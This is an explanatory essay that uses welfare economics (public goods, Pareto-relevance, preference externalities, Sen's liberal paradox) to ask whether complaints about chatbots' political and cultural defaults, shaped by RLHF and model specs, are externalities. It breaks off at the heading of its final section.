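# Are complaints about a chatbot's political and cultural defaults complaints about externalities?

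## What a chatbot default is and what economists mean by an externality

Users rarely tell a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini what political or cultural stance to take. A chatbot's default is how it answers when the user has given no instruction on the matter in dispute. People complain about defaults, especially when an answer touches on race, history or party politics. Some writers on AI have borrowed the economics term "externality" for the harm that AI systems do to people other than their users. Whether the term fits a complaint about a default depends on what the complaint is about.

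A user asks a chatbot for a picture of the Founding Fathers of the United States, gets a group of men and women of several races in eighteenth-century dress, and objects. Such objections were common in February 2024. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that Google paused part of its Gemini chatbot that month after critics called the company "woke". The user may be objecting that he needed an accurate picture and did not get one. He may dislike the rule Google chose for everybody's pictures, whether or not he ever needs one himself. Or he may worry that somebody else's picture will circulate and mislead people who never used the chatbot. Only this last worry is about an externality in the usual economic sense. To see why, we need to know where defaults come from and what economists count as an externality.

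### How a default arises

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. Some countries, languages and opinions fill more of that text than others, and the model's answers pick up some of this imbalance, even though nobody writes a political view into the model at this stage. Image models learn in a similar way from captioned pictures, so a request for "a doctor" tends to produce the kind of doctor most common in the collection.

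The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The company shows annotators two answers to the same request and asks which is better. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers then pool these comparisons and train the model on them, either directly or through a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much annotators would like them. The usual statistical assumption is that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(u(y) − u(y′)), where u is the value the person puts on an answer and σ(a) = eᵃ/(1 + eᵃ) turns any difference in value into a number between 0 and 1.

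Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer a cautious answer about abortion and 30 prefer a blunt one. A single pooled score fitted to these votes puts the cautious answer ahead by about 0.85, the natural logarithm of 70/30, and training pushes the model towards caution for every user. The pooled votes look the same whether two groups disagree firmly or a single group is undecided. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite several recent studies in which RLHF gave too little weight to minority groups.

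Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic has a "constitution" for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes Model Spec. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), every instruction has one of five levels of authority, and a higher level beats a lower one:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What a user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
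| System | OpenAI, in the Spec, its policies or a system message | Nothing |
| Developer | The firm that builds an application on the model, or a default in the Spec | Nothing |
| User | The user, or a default in the Spec | Replace the default with an explicit instruction, unless a higher level forbids it |
| Guideline | A default in the Spec, mostly on tone and style | Replace it explicitly or merely by context |

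OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

Political even-handedness is a user-level default. A model may drop its formal tone because the user writes casually, but according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), truthfulness and objectivity should give way only to an explicit instruction. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example from the new version, in which users who have told ChatGPT that they are committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they have asked for a partisan view. OpenAI therefore intends people of different political convictions to receive the same kind of answer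 until they ask for something else. However, it concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Two further layers act at the moment of use. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the company, or a developer building on its model, places before the user's first message. It can change the default overnight without retraining. Users may not know that it exists, as OpenAI acknowledges, and they cannot overrule it. OpenAI has promised never to use system prompts to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. The promise does not cover other firms, which remain free to build a partisan chatbot on the same model.

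The other layer is prompt rewriting, which matters mostly for images. Some products pass the user's request to a language model, which expands it into a longer description. The image generator receives only the expanded version. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 worked this way inside ChatGPT in 2023. If the language model adds details about the people in the picture, the user sees the result without having seen the added words.

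A user cannot undo pre-training or RLHF and can seldom switch off the rewriting, but a plain request will often outweigh all three. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the Google executive who explained the company's error, wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. When a clear request doesn't change the answer, the problem is a defect in the product rather than its default, whatever anyone's politics.

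### What counts as an externality

A dye works on a river can save $100 a day by emptying its vats into the water. The dye kills fish worth $300 a day to a fishery downstream. The owner of the dye works considers only his own costs, so he pollutes, although he and the fisherman together end up $200 worse off. The fisherman neither buys nor sells the cloth, did not agree to the pollution and is not paid for it. Economists call this an externality, or spillover, meaning a cost or benefit that one party's action imposes on another who did not agree to it and is not compensated. Under this definition, if the owner paid the fisherman enough to make him consent, the fish would still die, but there would be no externality. Externalities can also be benefits, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard and the neighbour pays nothing.

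Many similar losses fall outside the definition. Suppose city families buy second homes in a village and house prices rise. A young villager who hoped to buy is worse off, without having agreed to it or been compensated. Economists call this a *pecuniary* externality because it works through a price. Any extra money the villager pays goes to the seller, whereas the fish that die in the river are lost to everyone. An externality in the narrow sense is a real effect, like the dead fish. An illustrator whose fees fall because clients now use an image generator is, like the villager, harmed through a price. The fall may be hard on her and may call for a policy, but it is not an externality in the narrow sense.

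Harm that a buyer does to himself is also not an externality. A man who drinks too much suffers his own headache the next morning, but if he drives home and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's injuries are an externality. Similarly, a wrong or irritating answer from a chatbot affects the person who asked for it, and he chose to use the product. He may have chosen badly because he could not judge the quality beforehand or because the alternatives were no better, but economists call those problems imperfect information and market power, not externalities.

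### One version for everybody

This leaves the user who got what the product offers and was not harmed by anyone else's use, but still dislikes how the chatbot answers. Economics also covers his complaint, under a different heading.

Paul Samuelson, in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), analysed goods that people consume in common, so that one person's consumption takes nothing away from another's. National defence is the usual example. A hawk who wants the army doubled and a pacifist who wants it abolished both live under the same army. People who buy bread all face the same price and choose how much to buy, whereas everyone gets the same amount of defence, however much or little they value it. To find the right amount of defence, we have to add up what a little more would be worth to each person and compare the total with what it would cost. Most people would still prefer a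 different amount.

A chatbot's shared default, like an army, is a uniformly provided good. Everyone gets the same version, so people with different tastes cannot all be satisfied. A chatbot is not a public good in Samuelson's full sense, though, because the company can shut out people who do not pay and each answer costs it something to produce.

Private sellers provide such goods too. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), Michael Spence studied a firm that must pick one level of quality for all its customers. The firm considers how a change in quality affects the price it can charge, which depends on the marginal customer, the one closest to leaving. Customers' total welfare depends on what the change is worth to all of them, including those who would have stayed anyway. The marginal customer may value the change more or less than the others do, so the firm can choose the wrong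 quality even though every sale is voluntary.

An invented example has both features. A chatbot has 100 subscribers and must have one default, A or B, for questions about politics. Sixty subscribers value a month of the chatbot at $30 with default A and $20 with default B. The other 40 value it at $12 with A and $25 with B. The price is $10, so everybody subscribes under either default.

Under A, each of the 60 gains $20 a month and each of the 40 gains only $2. Under B, the gains are $10 and $15. The total gain is slightly higher under A, at $1,280 compared with $1,200, but each of the 40 is $13 worse off than under B and may well complain. If the company sets its own price and keeps all 100 subscribers, it can charge at most $12 under A, because the 40 would leave at anything higher, and $20 under B. As in Spence's result, it picks the default that the subscribers as a group value less,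 in this case B, and the majority now has the grievance.

In neither case has anyone spilled anything on anyone. A thought experiment makes the difference plain. If the dye works closed, the fish would come back. If, under default A, the 60 cancelled their subscriptions tomorrow and the company left the default alone, each of the 40 would get exactly the same answers as before, worth exactly as much to them. Their loss comes from the version on offer and does not depend on other people using it. (The tastes of the 60 may have helped to decide which version the company offered. Wojtowicz and colleagues use "externality" widely enough to take in such effects of one person's preferences on another's welfare, and a separate name, participation externality, keeps that sense apart from the narrow one.)

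Unlike the army, a default does not have to be the same for everyone. If each subscriber could have the version he prefers, the gains would total $1,800, and nobody would have this reason to complain. Companies can partly achieve this through personalisation, which means letting answers differ by user through settings, instructions or learned preferences. Where an explicit instruction is enough to change the default, a dissatisfied subscriber who knows he can give one loses much less than $13, because he only has the nuisance of writing it.

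### Direct and social alignment

Research on AI alignment studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) objected that much of this work did not specify which people, and they used the concept of externality to separate two problems. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with its operator's, whether or not it harms others. Social alignment covers the welfare of everyone the system affects. They use the textbook definition of an externality, with its conditions about agreement and compensation, and their examples include a social platform that creates echo chambers and damages democratic processes. They want the operator to take externalities into account, not to reduce them all to zero.

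In one of Korinek and Balwit's illustrations, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, discovers that it sharply increases political polarisation, and does nothing. They call this a failure of social alignment, since the system met its operator's goal but harmed society. In a second version, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and they treat it as a failure of direct alignment because he had given the system too narrow a goal. The public suffers the same polarisation in both versions, so a failure of direct alignment does not rule out an externality. Someone complaining about a chatbot therefore has to address both whether the operator got what it wanted and whether outsiders were hurt.

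Chatbots also make it harder to say who the operator is. Korinek and Balwit define the operator as whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and they note that these could be different parties. With a chatbot they usually are, since a company trains the model, a developer may add a system prompt, and the user types the request. The man who wanted an accurate picture of the Founding Fathers can say that the system did not serve his goals. If the company had wanted exactly the picture he received, the system would have served the company's goals but not his, and he would still be a customer with a bad product rather than a bystander.

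Social alignment has a limit that matters for political defaults. Korinek and Balwit point to Condorcet's and Arrow's results that no general method turns the preferences of many people into one complete and consistent ranking, short of letting one person dictate. They therefore ask a system to respect only the rankings a society broadly agrees on, such as that saving lives is good. Social preferences don't settle the rest, and in some of these cases any choice the operator makes will be contentious. How a chatbot should talk about abortion or gun control is very likely one of them. Korinek and Balwit leave such conflicts for governance to resolve, and a person can lose one without anyone having imposed an externality on him.

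## Two definitions of externality and the different answers they give

Suppose a man wants blunt answers about gun control, but a chatbot gives him cautious ones because most of the people whose preferences went into its training liked caution. Under the textbook definition, nobody has imposed an externality on him. Under the wider definition that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, those people have, because he would get an answer closer to his liking if the company had left their preferences out. The facts are the same under both definitions, which differ only in whether we name other people as the cause of his loss. The choice still matters, because naming them leads naturally to the question of who should restrain them or make them pay.

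### Preferences, impact and welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each answer by a list of numbers, called features. One number might stand for how cautious the answer is and another for how long it is. Each person n has a matching list, θₙ (theta), which records how much he likes or dislikes each feature. The answer's value to him is the sum of each feature multiplied by his number for it, an operation written with a dot. The model is linear, meaning that a second unit of caution adds as much value as the first. Linearity is less restrictive than it sounds because a feature can itself be a complicated function of the text, but poorly chosen features will give poor results.

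When the model has to choose between two answers, α is the difference between their feature lists and p is the probability that the model gives the first one. The model's impact, ψ (psi), is the average of α × (p − ½) over all the questions people ask it after release. Subtracting ½ means that a model that chooses by coin toss has zero impact. If two answers differ only by one unit of caution, a model that always gives the more cautious one has an impact of +0.5 on caution, and a model that never does has an impact of −0.5.

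Person n's welfare is then θₙ·ψ. For example, a model might have an impact of 0.3 on caution and 0.1 on length. Someone who gives caution a weight of 2 and length a weight of −1 gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Someone who gives caution a weight of −2 and length a weight of −1 gets −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7, so he would do better with a model that chose at random.

The average in ψ covers everybody's questions, not just his own, so his welfare includes the value he puts on answers that strangers receive. He may care about those answers because they offend him or because they spread a lie about him. Both reasons are included in θₙ, and nobody can tell them apart from the number alone.

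The participation externality compares two trained models. One learns from everybody. The other learns from everybody except person n, with the remaining people's weights scaled up to fill the gap, and its impact is ψ₋ₙ. The effect of n on another person m is

Γ(n,m) = θₘ·(ψ − ψ₋ₙ).

The bracket is the change in the model from counting n, and θₘ converts that change into gains or losses for m. A positive Γ (gamma) means that m is better off because the company counted n. Wojtowicz and colleagues liken Γ to a charge in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a procedure for group decisions in which each participant pays for the loss their presence causes the others, although with a chatbot nobody makes such a payment.

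### Five people and one question

Suppose five people label a single disputed question. Three prefer answer A (θ = +1), two prefer answer B (θ = −1), and each always chooses the answer they prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if the questions in training match those after release, RLHF has the same effect on welfare as picking an annotator at random for each question and copying their choice. With one question, ψ is therefore the share of labels for A minus ½, or 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Each A supporter has a welfare of 0.1 and each B supporter −0.1.

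Leaving out one person at a time gives the participation externalities:

| Left out of training | Share for A among the rest | ψ | What counting this person does to each other A supporter | What it does to each other B supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 of 5 | 0.10 | | |
| One B supporter | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| One A supporter | 2 of 4 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

The model would lean further towards A without one of the B supporters. Counting him leaves each A supporter 0.15 worse off and the other B supporter 0.15 better off. None of the five has used the chatbot to do anything to anyone, and this B supporter only gave an honest opinion when asked.

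In a group of any size, removing anybody changes the share of labels, and so everyone else's welfare, as long as each side has at least one supporter. If all five people agreed, removing one would change nothing. So on this definition, disagreement over one shared model always produces an externality under RLHF of this kind. But one person's effect is tiny in a large group. With 600 A supporters and 400 B supporters, counting one B supporter lowers each A supporter's welfare by about 0.0006.

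If the five people instead have separate settings, each A supporter's version has ψ = 0.5 and each B supporter's has ψ = −0.5, so everybody's welfare is 0.5. Leaving one person out no longer affects anyone else, so all the participation externalities vanish. This assumes that each person cares only about the answers he gets. An A supporter who objects to strangers reading answer B would still be unhappy.

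Γ is a poor measure of how aggrieved people are. Suppose the company drops RLHF and picks the model with the highest total welfare. The three A supporters outweigh the two B supporters, so ψ = 0.5 and each B supporter's welfare falls from −0.1 to −0.5. If we leave out one B supporter, ψ is still 0.5, so he now has no effect on anyone. Among the thousand people, removing any one person would not change the result, so every Γ would be zero even though 400 people got the answer they liked less every time. The externality between the two camps remains, but it appears only if we leave out a whole camp at once.

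Annotators can also harm one another by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under the usual assumption that people choose partly at random, an annotator who exaggerates his preferences always pulls the model further his way. This is closer to the textbook externality, because one person's action harms others. In the five-person example nobody can gain by exaggerating, because each person already votes one way every time.

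### Protecting the harmed and restraining the influential

A company that accepts this picture might want to limit how badly any one person does. It could set a welfare floor, maximising total welfare without letting θₙ·ψ fall below some level for anyone. In the five-person example, the highest total comes at ψ = 0.5, where each B supporter has −0.5. A floor of −0.2 forces ψ down to 0.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a floor works by giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here everyone starts with a weight of 0.2, and each B supporter's rises to 0.3, so two of them count for as much as three other people.

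The externality bound addresses the opposite worry, that one person's strong preferences might pull the model away from what everyone else wants. For each person, it limits how far the average welfare of all the others may fall below a reference level. Suppose one of the two B supporters cares four times as much as anyone else, with θ = −4. He now outweighs the A supporters, so total welfare is highest at ψ = −0.5. The other four people have an average θ of 0.5, so their average welfare there is −0.25. If the company lets that average fall no more than 0.1 below the coin-toss level, ψ cannot go lower than −0.2. The bound leaves his weight at 0.2 and doubles everyone else's to 0.4.

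Wojtowicz and colleagues first described people in his position as having their weight reduced, then specified in a revision that the reduction is only relative to others. They sum up the contrast in two questions, "who is being harmed?" for the floor and "who is causing harm?" for the bound. Neither tool determines where the company should set the levels. They grant that this concentrates power in whoever sets the levels, and they leave open who that should be, which they call a question of governance.

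They tested the floor on real preferences from the Community Alignment dataset, which contains more than 200,000 choices between pairs of chatbot answers by over 3,000 annotators in five countries. They kept the 2,387 people who had made at least 20 choices, reduced the answers to 15 features and estimated a θ for each person. They calculated each person's welfare under several training rules. Some people did worse under RLHF than they would have with a coin toss, and some also did worse under the model with the highest total welfare. A floor removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more.

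Nearly all of that loss came from the small number of people whom the floor protected. If the company left one of them out, it would no longer have to protect him, and everyone else would gain. On the participation definition, he therefore imposes a large negative externality on the rest of the population. This result is awkward for anyone who takes "externality" to imply blame, because the people who fare worst under the majority's model count as harming the majority once they are protected.

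These are calculations from fitted preferences, and none of the 2,387 people reported a harm. The estimates of individual externalities are also unreliable. When Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's choices into two random halves and estimated all the externalities twice, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. The broad finding that a single model serves some people badly is better supported than any claim about how much one particular person makes another worse off.

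### The case for the wide sense

Economists have long stretched "externality" to cover disagreement. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock applied it to voting. They imagined a hundred farmers who decide by majority vote which local roads to repair, where each road serves only a few farms. Fifty-one farmers can form a coalition, vote to repair their own roads and tax all hundred for the work. The other 49 then pay for roads they never use. Buchanan and Tullock called such losses the external costs of collective decisions, meaning the costs a person expects to bear because of actions by others that he cannot control.

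External costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree. Under unanimity they are zero, because anyone who expects to lose can refuse until the others compensate him. But bargaining takes longer when more people have to agree. Buchanan and Tullock argued that a sensible person would choose the rule with the smallest sum of external and bargaining costs, and they didn't regard an external cost above zero as a fault in itself.

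Even on the textbook definition, the 49 farmers have a strong case for calling the tax an externality, since others imposed a cost on them without consent or compensation. They cannot decline the tax, whereas a chatbot subscriber can cancel or tell the chatbot to answer differently, so his case is weaker. A user whose employer or school requires him to use a particular chatbot with a fixed default is closer to the farmers, though he should probably complain to the employer or school.

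Markets can produce something similar without any vote. In *Preference Externalities* (1999), Waldfogel studied 246 local US radio markets. A station costs about the same to run whether it has a thousand listeners or a million, so a format goes on air only if enough people nearby want it. Each additional listener who shares your tastes therefore makes a station that suits you more likely. Waldfogel called this benefit a preference externality. He found large benefits within groups but little or no benefit across them. Cities with more Black residents had more stations aimed at Black listeners, while a larger white population did not increase the number of such stations and may have reduced it. Waldfogel concluded that small groups get less variety from the market.

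The losses can be larger where the market supports only one product. *Preference Externalities in Media Markets*, by Anderson and Waldfogel, notes that this is usual for daily newspapers. A single newspaper has to take some position between its readers' tastes, and a large group can pull it away from what a small group prefers. *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?*, an earlier study of Black and white newspaper readers, makes the general point that groups with very different preferences can hurt each other through product markets. A chatbot with a single political default is in much the same position as a town's only newspaper.

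Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, measured the imbalance in radio by calculating how much weight a planner would have to give each group's welfare to choose the stations that actually existed. The planner would have to weight a white listener's welfare two to three times as heavily as a Black listener's, and a non-Hispanic listener's one and a half to two times as heavily as a Hispanic listener's. No planner chose these weights, and they could arise without any broadcaster disliking any group. Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework uses the same kind of weights, but there a designer can set them on purpose.

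The wide definition covers a real loss, which can fall on the same people repeatedly. But the newspaper study calls its preference externalities "pecuniary", which would put them outside the narrow definition. The label fits less well here than it does for house prices in the village, because no one gains what a listener loses when his favourite format never goes on air. His loss may be a sign that the market offers the wrong mix of stations, but it doesn't follow that the other listeners did something to him by having different tastes.

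### The narrower test

Buchanan also supplied the best-known way to limit the concept, in the same year as his book with Tullock. In *Externality*, Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962) complained that economists used the term everywhere but seldom defined it rigorously. Under their broad initial definition, an externality exists if one person's welfare depends on an activity that somebody else controls. They then asked whether the affected person wants the activity to change, and whether he could gain from a change without making the person in control worse off. They called the externality Pareto-relevant, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, only if the answer to the second question was yes.

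The externality at the dye works is Pareto-relevant because the fishery could pay the owner $200 a day to stop dumping and both would gain. If dumping saved him $400 a day instead of $100, the fishery would still lose $300 and want him to stop, but it could not offer enough to persuade him. The externality would remain but would not be Pareto-relevant, so an economist concerned only with efficiency would have no reason to interfere, though a court or a moralist might still object.

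We can apply the same test to the grievances in the five-person example if we assume that a unit of welfare is worth the same amount of money to everyone. Under RLHF, ψ = 0.1. Moving to 0.5 would give the three A supporters 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total, and the two B supporters would lose 0.8 in total. The A supporters could compensate them and still come out ahead, so the effect is Pareto-relevant. At ψ = 0.5 the B supporters are much unhappier, but they couldn't compensate the A supporters for moving back, because any such move would take more from the three than it gave the two. Their loss is therefore not Pareto-relevant as long as one answer has to serve everybody.

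The verdict changes if the company can offer separate settings. These would raise each B supporter's welfare from −0.5 to 0.5, a total gain of 2, without reducing the A supporters' welfare. If the settings cost less than 2 to provide, everyone could gain. In that case, the B supporters lack a better product, and it is the company that can supply it.

Buchanan and Stubblebine's test also requires somebody to control the activity. The owner of the dye works can shut a valve. An annotator controls his own labels but not the default, which depends on thousands of other labels and on what the company does with them. A B supporter who stops using the chatbot changes nobody's answers, like the subscribers who cancelled in the earlier example. If he withdraws his labels but keeps using the chatbot, the next version's answers may change. A spillover in the narrow sense comes from what people do with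 the chatbot, whereas the participation externality comes from having their labels counted.

### Defaults that no annotator chose

Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework traces a default back to the people whose preferences the company counted. This is its main limit for complaints about politics and culture, because companies also set defaults by policy. Suppose the company in the five-person example adds an instruction to favour neither answer, so that ψ = 0. Compared with the RLHF model, each A supporter loses 0.1 and each B supporter gains 0.1. Leaving any one of the five out of training would not change the instruction or ψ, so every participation externality is zero. The A supporters' loss comes from the company's policy, not from the B supporters' participation.

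| What happened | Externality in the narrow sense | Participation externality |
|---|---|---|
| Most annotators preferred answer A, and a user who prefers B gets A | None | Yes, from the A supporters to the user |
| A written company rule leads to an answer the user dislikes | None | None, because leaving out any annotator changes nothing |
| A user's fake picture deceives people who have never used the chatbot | Yes, from the user to those people | None, unless somebody's labels made the model more likely to draw it |

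One could make the wide definition cover the second case by treating the company as one more participant with an enormous weight. But then the seller would be imposing an externality on its own customer, and every disappointing product would count as an externality.

Even the part of a default that comes from labels is partly the company's doing, because the company chooses the annotators, writes their instructions and decides which questions to show them. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that in ordinary RLHF, who enters the labelling pool already determines whose preferences count and how much. A user who suspects that other people's tastes have spoiled his chatbot will also find it hard to prove. He would need to compare it with a version trained without those people's labels, and for most commercial chatbots only the company could build one.

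## How to classify a complaint in five questions

A complaint about a chatbot often contains several claims of loss, so the five questions below apply to each claim separately. A transcript is usually enough to answer the first question, but the last may require research on people who never used the chatbot and a moral judgement about which losses should count. All five are worth answering even if an early one reveals a fault, because a defective answer from the chatbot can also harm a bystander.

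### 1. Did the user get what he asked for?

To tell whether the chatbot did what the user asked, we need the exact request, the settings, the earlier conversation and the answer. We should also repeat the request several times, because a chatbot's answers vary and the one that caused the complaint may be rare. If the user asked for one thing and got another, the product has a defect.

Requests usually leave something out, so we have to judge what the user meant. One check is to show the request and the answer to people with opposing politics. If both sides agree that the answer didn't do what the user asked, the answer is defective. If they split along party lines, the request probably left the disputed matter open and the chatbot's default decided it.

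The usual mistake is to treat an answer someone dislikes as a malfunction. Screenshots make this mistake easier because they can leave out an earlier message where the user told the chatbot to argue for one side.

### 2. Who bears the loss?

The loss may fall on the user who received the answer, on another user or on somebody who never uses chatbots. The classification depends on the person's part in the conversation that caused the loss, not on whether he has an account. A subscriber deceived by a stranger's fake picture is as much a bystander as someone who has never heard of the product. The evidence is something that happened to an identifiable person, such as a lost sale or an evening spent correcting a wrong answer. For a bystander, we also have to check that he did not agree to the loss and that nobody compensated him, because an externality in the narrow sense requires both.

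Someone can complain about a harm that fell on other people. An advocacy group that objects to the way a chatbot describes deaf people may have lost nothing itself. Any deaf users who got bad answers were harmed as customers, and any deaf applicants whom employers turned away because of the answers were harmed as bystanders.

### 3. Whose act caused the loss, and through what channel?

One question is who caused the problem. Another user may have asked for a false story and posted it. The firm may have trained the model to favour one side, or a developer may have written the preference into a system prompt. A government may have ordered the firm to adopt the default, in which case switching to a competitor under the same rule won't help the user. Published policies and legal texts provide some evidence, but the best evidence is a comparison between two versions of the chatbot that differ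 only in the suspected cause. Usually only the firm can make that comparison.

People tend to blame other users for a rule that the firm wrote, or to call every loss the firm causes an externality. The firm imposes an externality if its chatbot publishes a falsehood about someone who never used it and he loses work as a result. A poor answer to the firm's own customer is not an externality. When a loss passes through several people, each step needs its own evidence. Someone has to see the false answer, believe it, and then do something that harms the bystander.

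### 4. Would the loss remain if every user could choose his own setting?

If the loss would disappear once users had settings that were free, easy to find and reliable, the complaint is a disagreement over a uniformly provided good. Surveys can help if they include separate questions about which answer people want for themselves and which they want everybody to get. It is better evidence if a company introduces a setting and the people who change it then stop complaining.

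A loss that remains is not necessarily an externality, because the complainant may just object to the settings other people choose. Defenders of a company sometimes make the opposite mistake of assuming that nobody can lose from a default if a menu somewhere contains a setting to change it. The thought experiment identifies the kind of complaint but doesn't prove that the company has dealt with it.

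### 5. Is the loss more than displeasure at what the chatbot tells others?

By now the complainant would still object even if his own chatbot answered exactly as he liked. He may be harmed by what other people do with the answers they get, or he may just hate the idea that they get those answers.

The textbook definition of an externality does not clearly exclude displeasure, so we need an argument to leave it out. Displeasure makes a person worse off, and he neither agreed to it nor is compensated for it.

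To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the complainant would lose anything if he never found out what the chatbot said. A man whom a chatbot falsely calls a fraudster can lose a job without learning why, but someone appalled by what it tells strangers about immigration loses nothing until he hears about it.

There are two exceptions. The first is for things people come across themselves. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) accepts that a wish not to encounter pornography can justify limits on its public display, provided that the wish concerns a person's own experience and not how others should live. Similarly, people who come across a chatbot's answers on a public feed have a complaint that they would not have about a private conversation. The second exception is fear. A man who never uses a chatbot may be frightened by news that it urges strangers to attack people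 of his religion. He is afraid only because he knows about it, but he fears a further injury, so his fear is more than displeasure if the danger is real.

### Should displeasure count?

Liberals have an old reason for ignoring it. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the view that you should choose the colour of your walls even if most of the community would prefer them white, and that a majority "nosey enough" to care whether you sleep on your back or your belly should have no say in that. He then showed that even a very modest freedom of this kind can clash with the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one outcome to another if everyone does.

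In Sen's example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. Society then has to rank three outcomes:

- The prude reading the book is better than the lewd man reading it, because both men prefer it.
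- The lewd man reading the book is better than nobody reading it, because that is his own business.
- Nobody reading the book is better than the prude reading it, because that is the prude's business.

The ranking is circular, so there is no best outcome. Personal chatbot settings give people the same kind of freedom. Each user gets the answers he likes, but two users who care more about each other's answers than about their own might both be happier if they swapped answers. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since extended Sen's result to people who describe the same event differently, as users do when one calls an answer slanted and another calls it accurate.

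Allan Gibbard, another philosopher, proposed letting people trade their rights. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd man promised not to. Sen replied that the lewd man could not make sure the prude kept his promise, and that people who believe in minding their own business might refuse the deal. Chang answers that the first objection is only practical, and that anyone who refuses the deal shows he does not prefer it. That practical problem is severe for chatbots, because nobody can check what millions of strangers ask in private.

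The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and argued that such preferences should not count at all. Chang sets out Dworkin's distinction between a personal preference, for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an external preference, for what other people should get. A white applicant may favour a law school that excludes Black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. In Dworkin's view, a person's chance of getting what he wants should depend on how much others need the same resources, not on whether they approve of his way of life.

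An invented example shows what worried him. An assistant for schoolchildren serves 100 families and has one default for all of them. Sixty families would each pay $10 a month to have default A instead of B, and 40 would pay $10 to have B instead of A. A is better, because its supporters would pay $600 in total and B's would pay $400. Suppose that 500 people who don't use the assistant would each pay $1 a month for other people's children to get B. If we count them, B's total rises to $900, and the 60 families don't get A because of what outsiders think those families' children should hear.

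Dworkin called this "double counting". The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that ignoring the outsiders would be undercounting, since it denies equal concern to people who hold such preferences. Dworkin later explained that the phrase only summarised his argument. His main point was that anyone who adds up preferences on the principle that people count equally cannot be neutral towards a Nazi's wish that Jews count for less. Chang finds this too strong, because one can think a moral view false and still count the feelings of those who hold it. The argument would also exclude preferences based on attractive moral theories.

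The economist John Harsanyi at first proposed a narrower exclusion than Dworkin's. He excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but kept people's concern for their families and friends. Few people who object to a chatbot's answers about abortion are malicious, so Harsanyi's early rule would probably count many of their complaints, which Dworkin's would exclude. Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's wider exclusion.

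Kaplow and Shavell (2003) reject the whole exercise in *Fairness Versus Welfare*. They define well-being to include aesthetic pleasure, feelings for others and anything else that people value. If someone feels better knowing that vicious criminals get what they deserve, they would count that feeling just as they count his enjoyment of fine wine. They do not think an analyst's personal judgement should decide what matters to other people. On this view, the outsiders' $500 counts as much as the families' money, and welfare economics has no neutral reason to ignore it. Outsiders on the other side count too, so if 400 of them would each pay $1 for other people's children to get A, then A wins again, by $1,000 to $900. Chang complains that someone who counts political beliefs this way becomes partly a political pollster.

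Kornhauser (2003) objects that once preferences include people's concerns about justice, we should no longer combine them as Kaplow and Shavell want. Chang's compromise is to ignore external preferences unless everybody, all things considered, would prefer the same change. Kaplow and Shavell reply that under such rules, a difference of a fraction of a cent to one person could reverse the verdict. In any case, the users of a popular chatbot are never unanimous, so Chang's exception would hardly ever apply.

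Kaplow and Shavell are right that the exclusion is a moral choice and not a finding of economics. But we can sort complaints without deciding how much weight, if any, a company should give displeasure. It is useful to call displeasure a preference about others' answers and keep it separate from externalities, because the two require different evidence. We measure displeasure by asking people how strongly they feel, but to establish a further injury we have to find out what happened to them.

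### Harm in both directions

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) criticizes economists for asking how to restrain A when A harms B, and forgetting that protecting B would harm A. The two groups of outsiders are in the same position, because a company that removes a default one side dislikes imposes a loss on everyone who liked it.

Coase's example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. The third steer destroys $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, that steer costs him an extra $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without the steer, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more to him than the damage, so the legal rule changes who pays but not the size of the herd.

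Coase argued that when bargaining is costly, the initial assignment of rights affects what people do. Millions of users cannot meet to buy a different default from one another, so the company's initial choice tends to stay.

The third question remains useful despite Coase's point. We need to know that the cattle eat the crops before deciding whether to build a fence. But once we know who caused a loss, we still have to compare that loss with the loss from preventing it.

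### A parent's complaint

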